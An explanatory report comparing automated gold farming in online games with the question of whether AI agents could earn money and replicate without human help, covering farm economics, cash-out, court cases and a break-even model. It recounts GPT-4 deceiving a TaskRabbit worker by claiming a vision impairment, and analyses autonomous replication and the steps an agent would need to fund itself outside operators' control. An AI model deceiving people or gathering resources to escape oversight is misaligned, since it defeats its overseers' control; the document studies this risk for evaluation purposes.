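# What automated gold farming reveals about AI agents acquiring money on their own

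## What is gold farming, and why compare it with an AI agent that earns its own money?

Gold farming is collecting currency or goods in an online game to sell for real money. It started as a sideline for hobby players, became a business with paid workers in the early 2000s, and is now done largely by software. A game bot is a program that plays an account in place of a person, and a bot farm is a group of bot accounts that one owner runs for profit. Bots have earned money this way for about two decades, despite opposition from game companies. That record is relevant to people who study AI risk because they want to know whether an AI system could one day pay for its own upkeep without human help.

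### Game money and why people buy it

A massively multiplayer online game is a virtual world, run on a company's servers, in which thousands of people play at the same time, each controlling a character. The characters kill monsters, mine ore, make things and trade with one another. The largest of these games in 2008 was World of Warcraft, which had more than ten million subscribers according to Richard Heeks's *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (2008), the first broad academic review of gold farming. The company that runs a game, called the game operator, can see the game's records and close any account.

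Currency enters the game world through play, as when a dead monster drops coins or a shop run by the game pays a character for logs or ore. It leaves through what designers call gold sinks, such as fees and taxes. If the sinks are too weak, prices climb until newcomers cannot afford anything. Players fall back on barter when play yields too little currency. Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, studied one attempt to manage this balance in Old School RuneScape, a fantasy game from the British company Jagex. In December 2021 Jagex began taking 1% of most sales on the game's central exchange and using the proceeds to buy and delete high-level items that it thought had become too common. Players traded about 4.5 trillion gold pieces' worth of goods a day, or roughly $6.5 million at the price implied by an item that Jagex sells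 for real money and that players can resell for gold.

A game's operator could create unlimited gold at no cost, but it keeps gold scarce because scarcity makes the game worth playing. Scarcity also gives gold a price outside the game. Some players with more money than time buy it to keep up with friends who play more hours, or because they find gathering it dull. Surveys collected in the World Bank's *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (2011) suggest that about one online player in four bought something from unofficial sellers in a given year. Such purchases are generally called real-money trading (RMT), though Jagex calls them real-world trading.

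Most operators forbid gold farming. The World Bank study lists the usual complaints: rich players buy status that others worked for, professionals crowd ordinary players away from the best resources, bots are poor companions to play with, sellers fill the chat with advertisements, and a market for stolen gold gives thieves a reason to break into accounts. Operators also have a commercial motive, since many now sell currency and items themselves and unofficial sellers undercut them. In *Pay-to-Win Power*, Zheng (2026) calls the companies the most prominent participants in real-money trading.

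Players also blame gold farmers for inflation, but the evidence doesn't clearly support this. Heeks (2010), in *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading*, cites records showing that prices fell between October 2005 and June 2007 in EVE Online, a space game where farmers were active. Records from other games are mixed. A likely reason is that farmers supply goods as well as coins, and the extra goods push prices down.

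### From eBay auctions to bot farms

Players of text-based games were paying each other cash for items in 1987. Heeks traces the modern trade to three events in 1997. Ultima Online became the first online role-playing game with a mass audience. eBay opened, giving sellers a cheap place to advertise. And the Asian currency crisis led governments in the region to spend heavily on broadband while leaving many people out of work, some of whom opened gaming cafés or spent their time playing in them.

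At first the typical seller was an American player making gold in the evenings, perhaps with a friend or two. The buyer paid by cheque or money order, then met the seller in the game to collect the gold. In 2001 and 2002 some of these traders began hiring in Mexico and East Asia, while café owners in South Korea turned their premises into farms for local customers. Heeks thinks the number of farms began growing from dozens to thousands around the end of 2003. The workers in these "gaming workshops" were nearly all men between 18 and 25. They played 10 to 12 hours a day for around $150 a month plus food and a bed, and the owner usually paid them by the amount of gold they produced.

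Game currencies lost 85% of their value against the dollar between 2005 and 2009, according to Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits*, which attributes the fall to the number of new entrants. Falling prices favour the producers with the lowest costs, which gives bots an advantage because they don't need a place to sleep.

It is hard to say exactly when bots took over from human gold farmers. Players were accusing farms of widespread automation by 2005, but visitors to farms in those years often found people playing by hand. By 2011, according to an industry expert interviewed by the World Bank's researchers, bot farms produced 50% of the currency that retailers sold, farms with human players produced 30%, and hackers stole the remaining 20% from other accounts. The study also reports that a bot farm needed perhaps a tenth of the staff of a manual one. The percentages are one informant's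 estimate, but they fit the later literature, in which bot farms are the normal source of gold for sale.

Human farmers continued to work alongside bots. Zheng interviewed four people in the Chinese trade around World of Warcraft Classic, including the owner of a studio with five employees. Three of the four said bots competed with them or hurt their business, and all three routinely reported suspected bots to the game's operator, although they were breaking its rules too. Four interviews are too few to establish how much of today's gold comes from people, and Zheng's definition of a gold farmer excludes anyone who uses scripts.

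### How big was the business?

Nobody has properly measured the size of gold farming. In 2008, Heeks's best guess was that the trade was worth $500 million a year, though he thought it unlikely to be below $200 million and quite possibly above $1 billion. He estimated that it employed at least 150,000 people, and thought 400,000 somewhat more likely. He put 80–85% of them in China, but said the basis for that share was very weak.

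The range is wide because the estimates use different methods. Player surveys suggested that the average subscriber spent about $10 a year on farmed goods, which gives $200 million across 20 million subscribers. Data from Sony's official trading site for one of its games showed average spending of $46, which gives $920 million. Other estimates start from labour costs. If workers earn $145 a month and overheads equal wages, 150,000 workers imply $520 million and 400,000 imply $1.4 billion. Two years later Heeks favoured the higher figures and cited another writer's estimate of a million farmers and $10 billion.

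The World Bank study calculated its $3.0 billion figure for 2009 by multiplying the number of paying players in each region by the share who bought from unofficial sellers and by those buyers' average spending. The calculation seems to contain an error. The study lists spending of $369 per buyer for Europe, North America and Japan, but its total for those regions matches $87.50, the figure for developing countries. Using $369 would raise the world total to about $4.9 billion. When the IFC (2011), the World Bank's private-sector arm, announced the study, it said more than 100,000 people made a living from games and online micro-tasks combined. That seems hard to reconcile with Heeks's figure of 400,000 for games alone.

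These totals include services such as building up a customer's character, and they do not separate bots from people. The World Bank's informants estimated that currency made up more than three quarters of sales and that bots produced half of that currency, which would make bot-produced gold worth roughly one to two billion dollars a year at retail prices. This figure comes from multiplying two guesses, and the farms received only part of the retail price. Still, it is enough to show that automated earning in games was a real industry by 2009.

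### Why AI evaluators began to ask about money

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) connected to tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Autonomous replication is when an AI system sets up and sustains working copies of itself without human help. The worry is that operators who can switch off a model on their own servers would lose that control if it rented machines elsewhere and started new copies faster than anyone could find the old ones.

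Testing for this began with GPT-4. Before the model's release, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop if it started with a cloud server, a little money and an account for using a language model. ARC found the model ineffective at this, but it did not have the final version and could not train the model for the task.

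In one well-known episode from those tests, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the model had a lot of help, since the researchers supplied the resources and one of them prompted it along the way.

Later in 2023, ARC's evaluation team, now the separate organisation METR, named this concern "autonomous replication and adaptation". The team's paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), defines it as the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new challenges in the wild. The team's summary, *ARC Evals new report*, explains that if agents kept gaining resources and copying themselves with no clear upper limit, nobody could tell in advance how much damage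 they could do. AI companies took up the idea. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for it, the model completed some substeps but succeeded in none of 100 trials, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o is now long out of date, and evaluators have since built more detailed tests, such as RepliBench.

Running an AI model costs money because somebody has to buy or rent the processors, and the cost grows with every copy. *AI Finds A Way* describes full replication as acquiring capital, then renting cloud servers, then starting new copies. Copying is a separate skill from acquiring the money. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports AI systems that copied themselves, including the model, and could do so inside a local network, but this leaves open who would keep paying for the machines. An agent could steal computing power,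 much as hackers steal gold instead of farming it, but otherwise it has to earn money or be given it.

### What the comparison is

A bot farm and a self-supporting AI agent need the same loop. A program earns something of value, and someone or something converts it into money that can be spent elsewhere, a step known as cash-out. That money covers the running costs, which are computers and game accounts for a farm and mainly inference (running the model while it works) for an agent. Whatever remains pays for expansion through more accounts or more copies of the agent. Meanwhile, an opponent tries to break the loop. In a game, the opponent is the game's operator. Outside games, it could be a bank, a cloud provider, an online marketplace or the company that made the model.

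The main difference is that every documented bot farm had a human owner. Researchers treat the farms as organised groups of people. *Understand Watchdogs* (2020) describes groups that systematically manage huge numbers of bot characters for income, and *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) calls them industrialised and divides their bots into gatherers, sellers and bankers. In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (2018), the gatherers may be bots or low-paid workers, and the gold passes through brokers on its way to the customer. The record of gold farming therefore shows what automation earned under human direction. An owner could also add savings after a bad month, but an agent on its own could not count on that money.

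An AI agent might be able to do more than the gold-farming record shows. Most game bots repeat a narrow routine, and a person had to fix them when the game changed. A capable agent might do some of that repair work itself. But a farm's profits are little evidence of how well an agent would do if it had to find a business, open its own accounts and deal with customers, because the farm's owner had already done those things.

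There are therefore three separate questions: can a program earn money, can it keep what it earns, and can it do both without help? Gold farming shows that a program can earn money, at least for one narrow kind of work, since customers paid for bot-made gold for years. Keeping the earnings is harder. A bot can gather gold for a week and then lose it all along with its account, so a farm survives only if enough of its accounts sell their gold before the game's operator closes them.

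Gold farming offers no direct evidence about whether an AI agent can acquire money on its own. That evidence has to come from tests and trials of AI agents, where it matters a great deal who supplied the starting money, opened the accounts and stepped in when something broke.

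## How does a bot farm turn playing time into money, and which steps need people?

People still did much of the work in the gold farms that researchers have described in detail, even when software played the game. They obtained the game accounts, kept the bots running, dealt with buyers and owned the accounts that received the money. An owner could pay other businesses to do some of these jobs, which made a farm look more automatic than it was.

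Heeks used press reports, online commentary and other people's interviews to piece together how a gold-farming firm worked. Zheng interviewed a studio owner, a studio worker, a man who farmed alone and a customer service agent at a large trading company. Both accounts are mainly about farms with human players, so they give less detail about bots. They are still a good guide to how a bot farm sells its gold, because it has to use much the same channels.

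The table below covers the business from start to finish. The entries about people come mostly from these two accounts, and several of the entries about software are inferences from how online games work.

| Step | What software could do | What people did | What could stop the farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting accounts | Fill in sign-up forms | Register or buy accounts and arrange internet connections | A ban on an internet address that several accounts share |
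| Paying for access | Renew a subscription, or buy game time with gold | Supply a bank card and the first payment | A refused payment |
| Running the bot | Move, fight and gather | Choose the activity, deal with interruptions, repair the program | A game update or a moderator's visit |
| Gathering the gold in fewer accounts | Trade coins to a "banker" character | Decide when and how to move them | Closure of the banker's account with the gold still in it |
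| Finding buyers | Post advertisements | Approach players, build a reputation, agree a price | Too few orders |
| Delivering | Hand over the coins in the game | Arrange the meeting and settle disputes | A suspicious transfer, or a buyer who doesn't pay |
| Being paid | Record orders and payments | Open and own the payment account | Loss of the payment account |
| Buying replacements | Order new accounts | Decide whether the game is still worth farming | Too little cash left after a round of bans |

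### Getting accounts and paying for access

A farm runs many accounts to earn more and to survive the loss of a few. According to Heeks, by 2008 Jagex had found tens of thousands of money-making bot accounts on RuneScape registered from China. RuneScape had a free version, so a farm could replace free accounts cheaply, but that version offered only a small part of the game and fewer ways to earn. World of Warcraft charged about $15 a month in Western countries.

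Access to the game was a small expense for a farm with human workers. Heeks reproduces the monthly accounts of a Beijing firm that farmed World of Warcraft in 2005 and 2006 with ten workers and a manager. Of its $2,790 in costs, the firm spent $1,385 on wages, $150 on game subscriptions and $300 on a proxy server, a machine in the United States that relayed its internet traffic. An owner who replaced the workers with bots would save most of the wages, but would still need the connections and would probably want more game accounts.

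In Old School RuneScape, a player can also pay for access with gold, as Popplewell (2026) explains in *R v Andrew Lakeman*, a Court of Appeal judgment about stolen gold. Jagex sells bonds, which cost £6 each at the time of the theft and give the holder 14 days of membership. On the game's central exchange, a bond recently sold for about 13 million gold pieces. Popplewell thought a player might need 15 hours of in-game tasks to earn that much. A bot that earned gold at the same rate around the clock could therefore buy two weeks of access in less than a day, without a bank card. This makes access the easiest cost for a program to cover by itself, at least in this game.

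Keeping the accounts open is harder. Shizizuo (a pseudonym), the studio owner in Zheng's interviews, lost six accounts at once when the game's operator banned the internet address they shared. A studio banned this way has to find a new address before it can start again. People who farm alone in internet cafés can get around such a ban more easily, by moving to another café. Gold farmers rarely appeal bans, because they know they have broken the rules and expect to lose.

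### Running and repairing the bot

Heeks compares the workers in charge of bots to people who mind machines in a factory. The bot workers stepped in when another player, a moderator or an event in the game interrupted the routine. A moderator might message a character to check whether a person was playing, and a simple bot would keep chopping wood without replying.

Game updates can also break a bot. Suppose a bot walks to a group of trees, cuts logs until its bag is full, and carries them to a bank. If an update moves the bank or changes the data that the bot reads from the game, the routine fails. Somebody then has to notice the failure, work out what changed, rewrite the program, test it and install the new version on every machine. Accounts in the same farm often run the same program, so one update can stop all of them on the same day. Zheng's interviews can't show how often updates stopped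 farms or for how long, since the interviewees played by hand.

A bot that works perfectly can also stop making money. If too many farms sell the same ore, its price drops and the owner has to find other work for the accounts. One owner quoted by Heeks took this seriously enough to assign three of his 20 staff to research the most efficient ways to farm gold and to raise customers' characters to higher levels. Another three, chosen for their English, did the marketing, and the remaining workers farmed in four groups, each led by its best player.

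A game may eventually lose its players. Zheng describes small studios and solo farmers who then abandon their accounts and learn another game from scratch. A trading company can simply remove the old game from its website and recruit suppliers for a new one. A farm without people would need to recognise that its game was losing players, choose another, and obtain accounts and a working bot before its savings ran out.

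### Finding buyers and delivering the gold

Large farms divide the work among characters. In Heeks's list of roles, some characters earn gold by killing monsters, gathering materials or making goods. A "banker" stores the proceeds and may carry them to another part of the game, a "dealer" hands gold to customers, and "marketers" advertise. Advertising and delivery attract attention, so keeping the stock on a separate character means a farm doesn't lose all of it along with an advertising account. But the banker is a weak point, since it may hold the output of many other accounts.

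Heeks considers advertising one of the easier roles to automate. According to Zheng, large trading companies create many low-level characters to send advertisements to strangers. Game operators close these accounts quickly, and the companies treat the loss as a normal cost.

Shizizuo's studio finds customers through more personal contact. It sells gold to Chinese players on a single North American server of World of Warcraft Classic. Shizizuo and his employees create characters, join different Chinese guilds (clubs of players), and message members who might want gold. Guild leaders sometimes help. The studio has gained more than 200 customers this way, with only six people.

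The sale usually takes place partly outside the game. In Old School RuneScape, as Popplewell describes it, buyer and seller agree terms on a trading website or Discord, a chat service. Their characters then meet in the game, where the seller hands over the gold, and the buyer pays separately in ordinary money or cryptocurrency. At the time of the theft in that case, unofficial sellers charged about £2.70 for the amount of gold a player could get for a £6 bond. If earning that much gold took about 15 hours then too, an ordinary player's time was worth roughly 18p an hour. This helps explain why sellers want either very cheap labour or a lot of bots.

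Since the gold and the money move separately, one side has to trust the other. Shizizuo once lost $230 when a customer took the gold and logged off without paying. Neither side can easily complain to the game's operator, because both have broken its rules. Sellers therefore rely on reputation. Shizizuo refunds customers who cancel, and Rou, the solo farmer, gives returning customers discounts. A chatbot could probably handle most of these conversations. Winning a guild leader's confidence might be harder, but that is a guess.

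Game operators look for large transfers of gold that have no obvious purpose. Zheng reports that farmers disguise some of these transfers as ordinary trade, in which a cheap item sells for far too much at the game's auction house. A program could also do this, but a person must first decide which transfers are likely to look suspicious.

### Paying someone else to sell

A farm can avoid dealing with customers altogether by selling its gold to a broker. Rou often prefers to do this because advertising in the game risks a ban. Large trading companies leave the farming to others. They take the customer's order and payment through a website, then ask the solo farmer with the best price to deliver. Tian, the customer service agent whom Zheng interviewed, works for one such company, which has more than 20 employees.

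Selling through a broker is expensive. Heeks estimates that the broker typically kept half of the retail price, while the farm got a third and the workers got a sixth. In one Chinese firm in 2007, workers received $1.25 for every 100 World of Warcraft gold, the firm sold it for $3, and the final customer paid $8. By mid-2008, customers paid about $2 for the same amount, while someone with gold to sell could get only 30 to 80 cents.

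For a bot farm, the broker's share can be worth paying because the broker employs the people who deal with customers, so the farm needs no customer service staff of its own. Unattended bots could in principle gather gold and deliver it in bulk to one regular buyer for weeks without anyone at the farm speaking to a customer.

### Whose name is on the payment account?

A farm makes money only when somebody pays for its gold. Zheng's interviewees mention WeChat, Alipay and PayPal, and Tian said that one trading company, Zhengchen, used the money-transfer app Remitly for international payments. Services like these generally verify a customer's identity before letting them hold or move money, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The account therefore belongs to a person or a registered company. A program can log in and send payments, but if the provider asks for a new identity document,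 the owner has to produce one.

A payment account is also harder to replace than a game account. A farm can open 100 game accounts and expect to lose most of them. If it loses the owner's payment account, it may have to borrow another person's identity or find someone willing to receive the money for it. Cryptocurrency eases this problem somewhat, because a program can hold it without showing identity papers, but the problem returns when the farm needs to pay a supplier who accepts only ordinary money.

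### Selling bots instead of gold

Someone who writes a good bot can farm with it or sell copies to other people. Farming and selling bots are separate businesses, even if the same person does both.

A software seller collects licence fees in ordinary money from farm owners and from players who want to skip the dull parts of a game. The seller doesn't have to store or deliver gold, and a fall in the price of gold hurts the seller only indirectly, when farmers stop renewing their licences. If an operator bans a customer's accounts, the customer bears the immediate loss. But the seller needs a public shop to attract buyers, which gives the operator somebody to sue. If an update breaks the bot, every customer has to wait for the same repair.

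A farm that buys its software doesn't need its own programmer, and it shares the cost of repairs with the seller's other customers. But it depends on the seller, and a game operator that learns to recognise a popular bot can find many farms at once. A bot maker's sales are poor evidence of what bots earn in games, because the maker gets paid whether or not the customer ever sells any gold.

### What two court cases show about cash-out

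Gold sellers seldom publish their accounts, so some of the better figures on cash-out come from disputes with the authorities. Heeks mentions two early examples. South Korea's tax service caught an entrepreneur who had made $9.6 million between 2003 and 2006 from gold that Chinese workers farmed in the game Lineage II. In 2006 Japanese police arrested a Chinese student who had made $1.3 million in two years and sent $850,000 of it to China. Courts dealt with two more cases in 2026, both about gold from RuneScape games, though neither concerned a bot farm.

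One of them began with a tax inspection in Lithuania. A company called Žaidimų valiuta had bought RuneScape gold and resold it at higher prices through Facebook and Discord. The Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, in *VAT Principles for Gaming “Gold” in Light of Case C-472/24*, gives the company's revenue as €199,580 in 2021, €163,428 in 2022 and €52,476 in 2023, or about €415,000 in total. The company had to pay its suppliers out of this revenue, and it reported losses for tax purposes. Lithuania's Tax Disputes Commission, which heard the company's complaint, says the suppliers included individuals and other companies. Some of them may have used bots, but the case was about the reseller's tax and did not depend on how anyone had obtained the gold.

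The tax authority demanded €46,688 in value added tax (VAT), about 11% of the three years' revenue. The company argued that it was trading in a virtual currency and should be exempt, like exchanges between Bitcoin and ordinary money. On 5 March 2026 the EU Court of Justice disagreed, because players can use the gold only inside the game. The Tax Disputes Commission's *The ECJ has ruled that the sale of gold coins* (2026) explains that the seller owes VAT on the full price rather than only on the difference between buying and selling prices. Paying VAT on the full price is a heavy burden for a reseller with a thin margin.

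The British theft case concerned Andrew Lakeman, who worked for Jagex as a developer on Old School RuneScape. In 2018 he got into 68 players' accounts and took about 705 billion gold pieces, which he sold for Bitcoin and ordinary money. Jagex valued the gold at £543,123, or roughly 77p per million pieces.

Lakeman's lawyers argued that he could not have stolen the gold because it was not property. The trial judge agreed, partly because the supply of gold was unlimited and one player's wealth did not prevent others from earning more. In January 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that the gold was property under the Theft Act 1968. Popplewell pointed out that each paper clip is property even though a manufacturer can make any number of identical ones. Once a player spends a gold piece, nobody else can spend it, and a thief who takes it deprives the player of its use. The game's ban on outside sales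 made no difference, because people can steal illegal drugs even though the law forbids selling them.

The ruling settles only what counts as property for the offence of theft. It does not give anyone a right to sell gold or to demand money for it from Jagex. The Supreme Court later refused Lakeman permission to appeal, according to the law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation*.

Lakeman pleaded guilty and on 3 September 2026 received a three-year sentence, suspended for two years. GamesRadar+ reported in *Court sentences disgraced Old School RuneScape dev who stole players' gold* that investigators found he had banked more than £364,829 from cryptocurrency dealers. The article puts his gains from the scheme at over £300,000, so some of the banked money may have come from elsewhere. Both figures are well below Jagex's valuation. He may have sold at a discount or kept some of the gold, and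 the price of Bitcoin may have moved before he cashed it in. The case is good evidence that buyers would take several hundred thousand pounds' worth of gold from one seller. Because Lakeman stole the gold, the case can't show whether farming that much would have been profitable.

In all four cases, a named person or company was held responsible for the money. This is only weak evidence that cashing out usually requires someone's identity, because cases like these come to light when the authorities find someone to tax or prosecute. A seller who stayed anonymous would not appear among them.

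### Has any farm run without people?

There is no clear documented example of a bot farm running the whole process without people. The firms Heeks describes had managers, technical staff and people who dealt with customers. Even the bot farms in the World Bank's study needed some staff, though far fewer than manual farms.

This evidence is thin, because none of it comes from a search for unattended farms. Heeks and Zheng wrote mainly about human players, and the court cases began with a theft and a tax inspection. A serious search would cover bot makers' forums, business records seized by the police and game operators' files on banned accounts. Until someone does that, the lack of a known example doesn't show that no such farm has existed. The owner of a successful unattended farm would also have reason to keep quiet, since publicity would invite bans and competitors.

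Some farms have quite likely run unattended for days or weeks. An owner could rent a bot, pay for access with gold, sell everything to one broker and check the balance once a week. The farm would take very little of the owner's time, but it would still depend on the programmer who repairs the bot, the broker's staff and a payment account in somebody's name. A farm with no human owner would have to find and pay for those services itself, and nothing in these accounts of gold farming suggests that one ever did.

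## When does a bot farm pay for itself?

A bot farm pays for itself if its average account earns more before being banned than it costs to buy and run. Few owners have published enough figures to check this directly. The simple model below is this report's own, and its first example uses invented numbers.

### The break-even lifetime

The model has five quantities:

- v is the money the farm gets for an hour's worth of gold, after fees to brokers and payment services.
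- s is the share of the gold that the farm loses, for example when an operator closes an account that still holds some.
- c is the cost of running the account for an hour, including computers, electricity and internet connections.
- a is the cost of a new account, including any game time the farm has to buy in advance.
- H is the account lifetime, the number of hours the account runs before the operator bans it.

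In each hour the farm keeps v(1 − s) and spends c. Over the life of the account, that gives:

Profit per account = H(v(1 − s) − c) − a

The break-even lifetime is the value of H at which the profit is zero:

Break-even lifetime = a / (v(1 − s) − c)

This works only if the denominator is positive. An account that costs more per hour to run than it brings in never breaks even, and it loses more money the longer it lasts.

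The replacement ratio is the number of new accounts that one account's net earnings can pay for before its ban:

Replacement ratio = H(v(1 − s) − c) / a

A ratio above one means a profit, but the ratio is more useful than the profit figure for thinking about growth. A farm with no other source of money can expand only if each account earns enough to pay for more than one new account.

Suppose an hour of play produces gold worth $0.30, the farm loses 20% of its gold, running the bot costs $0.05 an hour, and a new account costs $12. Each account then clears 19 cents an hour and breaks even after about 63 hours. An account that lasts 160 hours, nearly a week of continuous play, clears $30.40, for a replacement ratio of 2.5. One that lasts 8 hours clears $1.52, for a ratio of 0.13.

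If the first kind of farm started with ten accounts and reinvested everything, it would have about 400 after four rounds, in less than four weeks. The second kind would earn enough in its first day to replace only one of its ten accounts. The bots play equally well in both cases, so the game's operator can end a farm's growth just by banning accounts earlier, which is why the shorter account lifetimes of 2026 matter.

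A run of early bans can also leave a farm short of money, even if its accounts last long enough on average to be profitable. If the game's operator bans all 100 of a farm's accounts after 8 hours, the farm has spent $1,200 on accounts and cleared $152, enough for 12 replacements. Even if later accounts last much longer, the farm first has to rebuild from those 12 or find more money. Large farms seem to prepare for this. Icy Veins' *Very Shortly Retired Bot-Buster Returns, Exposing Botting Mafia's 3 Million Dollar Industry* describes a group with 12,000 World of Warcraft bots that keeps 1,000 fresh accounts ready so it can resume within a day or two of a wave of bans. At $12 each, those spare accounts would tie up $12,000.

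The example also assumes that a new account starts earning immediately. *Online Fantasy Games Pay Real Money for Desperate Venezuelans*, Capital Markets in Africa's reprint of a December 2017 Bloomberg story, describes a team of human farmers whom Jagex had banned from RuneScape several times. After a ban, they spent weeks building up new characters before they made any money. In the example, 40 hours of unpaid preparation would raise the break-even lifetime from 63 hours to 114.

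### How realistic are the numbers?

Most published figures for hourly earnings come from people playing by hand. Heeks reproduces the monthly accounts of a Beijing firm where each worker collected 200 World of Warcraft gold per 12-hour shift in 2005–06. The firm sold the gold for $17 per 100, or $2.83 per hour worked.

Farmers in Venezuela were earning far less a decade later. *The Gold Game* (Caracas Chronicles, 2017) put earnings from killing green dragons in RuneScape at about $0.50 an hour. Bloomberg reported that most Venezuelan gold farmers made a couple of dollars a day. That is just under 20 cents an hour if they worked 11-hour days, as farmers at one café did. Popplewell's figures for Old School RuneScape in 2018 imply 18p an hour, or roughly 24 US cents, and a farmer who sold through a broker would have received less.

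The best available figures for bots are weak. An anonymous bot owner told Icy Veins' source that six World of Warcraft bots made about $2,000 a month between them, while its article uses a more cautious $250 per bot. At those rates, a bot running all day would make 35 to 46 cents an hour. The article also estimates that the 12,000-bot group spends $1 million a month on subscriptions, cloud services and maintenance, or about 12 cents per bot per hour.

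The Beijing firm's accounts imply a similar running cost. It spent $685 a month on subscriptions, connections and electricity for ten workers. If ten bots had played around the clock instead and doubled the electricity bill, each would have cost about 11 cents an hour, excluding computers, wages, food and rent. The two estimates are many years apart, so their agreement may be a coincidence. But if the running cost were 12 cents an hour instead of 5, the break-even lifetime in the example would rise to 100 hours.

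The cost of an account depends on the game. A month's RuneScape membership rose from $13.99 to $14.99 in March 2026 (PC Gamer, *RuneScape's monthly membership now costs as much as a World of Warcraft*). Existing members could keep their old rate unless they unsubscribed on or after 9 April (Jagex, *Membership and Bonds Price Change*, 2026). A farm that keeps replacing accounts would therefore pay the new price.

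A monthly fee works out at about 2 cents an hour if the account survives the month, but $1.87 an hour if the operator bans it after 8 hours. So the first month's fee belongs in the cost of the account, a, even though it looks like a running cost.

Accounts that avoid bans can pay for later months of their subscriptions with in-game gold. In Old School RuneScape, earning enough gold for a month takes about 4.5% of a non-stop account's time. In World of Warcraft, a bot that makes 30,000 gold an hour can cover a month's subscription in seven or eight hours, or about 1% of the month, according to Mein-MMO's *WoW*.

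Some games also have a purchase price. In an interview quoted by Gameranx, a man who farmed Diablo 3 said he started with two accounts at $79.95 each and a bot licence for about 40 Australian dollars. He bought all his later accounts with his profits or with gold, so the farm evidently paid for its own growth, at least for a while. If an account costs $80 and the other numbers from the example stay the same, each account would need about 420 hours to break even.

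| Quantity | Example | Real figure | Game and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, value of an hour's gold | $0.30 | $2.83 | World of Warcraft, by hand, 2005–06 | Heeks |
| | | $0.50 | RuneScape, by hand, 2017 | Caracas Chronicles |
| | | about $0.24 | Old School RuneScape, at 2018 prices | Popplewell |
| | | $0.35–0.46 | World of Warcraft, bots, undated | Icy Veins |
| c, running cost per hour | $0.05 | about $0.11 | World of Warcraft, adapted from a manual farm, 2005–06 | Heeks |
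| | | about $0.12 | World of Warcraft, bots, undated | Icy Veins |
| a, cost of a new account | $12 | $14.99 | RuneScape, one month, 2026 | PC Gamer |
| | | $79.95 | Diablo 3, undated | Gameranx |

The example's earnings look about right for recent years, but its costs are probably too low. These figures come from different games and dates, so they can't show what any one farm earned.

### A model that plays, or a model that writes the bot

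A language model could take over some of the human work in a farm. Whether that pays depends on how often the farm has to run the model.

Suppose the model directs every move, checking the state of the game before each action, and inference costs $1 an hour. The running cost in the example rises to $1.05 an hour, while the account still brings in 24 cents an hour after losses. The farm therefore loses 81 cents an hour, however long the account lasts. Over 160 hours, it loses about $142, including the price of the account.

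If the model writes an ordinary script once, for $20, and 100 accounts use it, each account costs 20 cents more. The break-even lifetime rises from 63 hours to 64, and the replacement ratio at 160 hours is still about 2.5.

If the model directs every move, the operator pays for it every hour on every account, whereas a model that writes a script is a one-time cost, because the script then runs on cheap hardware without it. With the example's numbers, a model that directs every move would have to cost less than 19 cents an hour for an account to break even at all, and less than 11.5 cents an hour to break even within 160 hours.

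The farm also needs enough accounts to cover the cost of the script. An account that lasts 160 hours has $18.40 left after covering its own costs, so a single account couldn't cover a $20 script. A farm with 100 such accounts could spend up to $1,840 on scripts in each round without losing money, so it could afford a new $20 script after every game update if the model could write one without help.

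A middle course is to let the script play and call the model only when something unexpected happens. If the model works for three minutes in every hour at the same rate, it adds 5 cents an hour to costs, and the break-even lifetime rises to 86 hours. A farm could cover this cost if its accounts lasted most of a week.

Agents already play this way in tests. In *RuneBench*, agents write and run short TypeScript programs that control a character on an emulated RuneScape server. They also get a folder of guides from the game's wiki. The benchmark scores how fast a character gains experience, not how much money it makes. The agents were at a disadvantage on shorter tasks because they spent many minutes reading the guides before starting, and some models were slow. A farm could accept a slow start if the resulting script ran for weeks on many accounts.

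A $20 budget for a script doesn't look absurdly low. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested eight models on 21 small programming tasks in a web application, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84% of its runs at about $0.52 per run, so $20 would pay for 38 attempts. A bot for a live game is a bigger job than any of those tasks, though, and the model would have to test it on accounts that the operator might ban. Sol's runs took about five minutes each, which works out to about $6 an hour, so $1 an hour for continuous play may be optimistic for a similar model. A much cheaper model might get below the 19-cent limit, but it would also have to play well enough to earn the 30 cents.

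Gold farming pays badly, which is part of the problem. At the Beijing firm's $2.83 an hour, an account with a $1-an-hour model directing every move would have broken even in about 10 hours, but those earnings did not last.

### What happens when more farms join?

The Beijing firm took in $10,200 a month. Its profit of $7,410 was 265% of its costs, though it had to share the profit with its contacts abroad. Heeks calculates that the firm would have stopped making money if the price of 100 World of Warcraft gold had fallen below about $4.70, and says the price fell below that some time in 2007.

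This is a single balance sheet, and the writer who published it gave no source and left out the cost of computers. Other farms did much worse. A Chinese firm with about 40 workers made roughly $290 in monthly sales per worker in 2006, compared with $1,020 in Beijing. Heeks thinks it was probably barely breaking even.

By Heeks's figures, the leading games' currencies lost about 75% of their value against the dollar between June 2005 and June 2008, apparently because new farms undercut the old ones. Gold farming is easy to copy. Three of the farmers Zheng interviewed learned their methods from public sources such as videos and live streams, so a profitable technique is unlikely to stay private for long.

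Heeks considers several reasons why farms survived the fall in price. One is that workers began producing more gold. In 2005 and 2006 they typically earned 200–300 World of Warcraft gold in a 12-hour shift. After the game's operator added new ways to earn in 2007, guides for players said 100 an hour was easy. At the retail price of mid-2008, that hour's gold was worth about $2, not drastically less than the $2.83 in Beijing. But the extra gold probably helped push the price down. Heeks also thinks farms accepted smaller profits and sold directly to customers instead of through brokers. He found little evidence on whether automation had helped.

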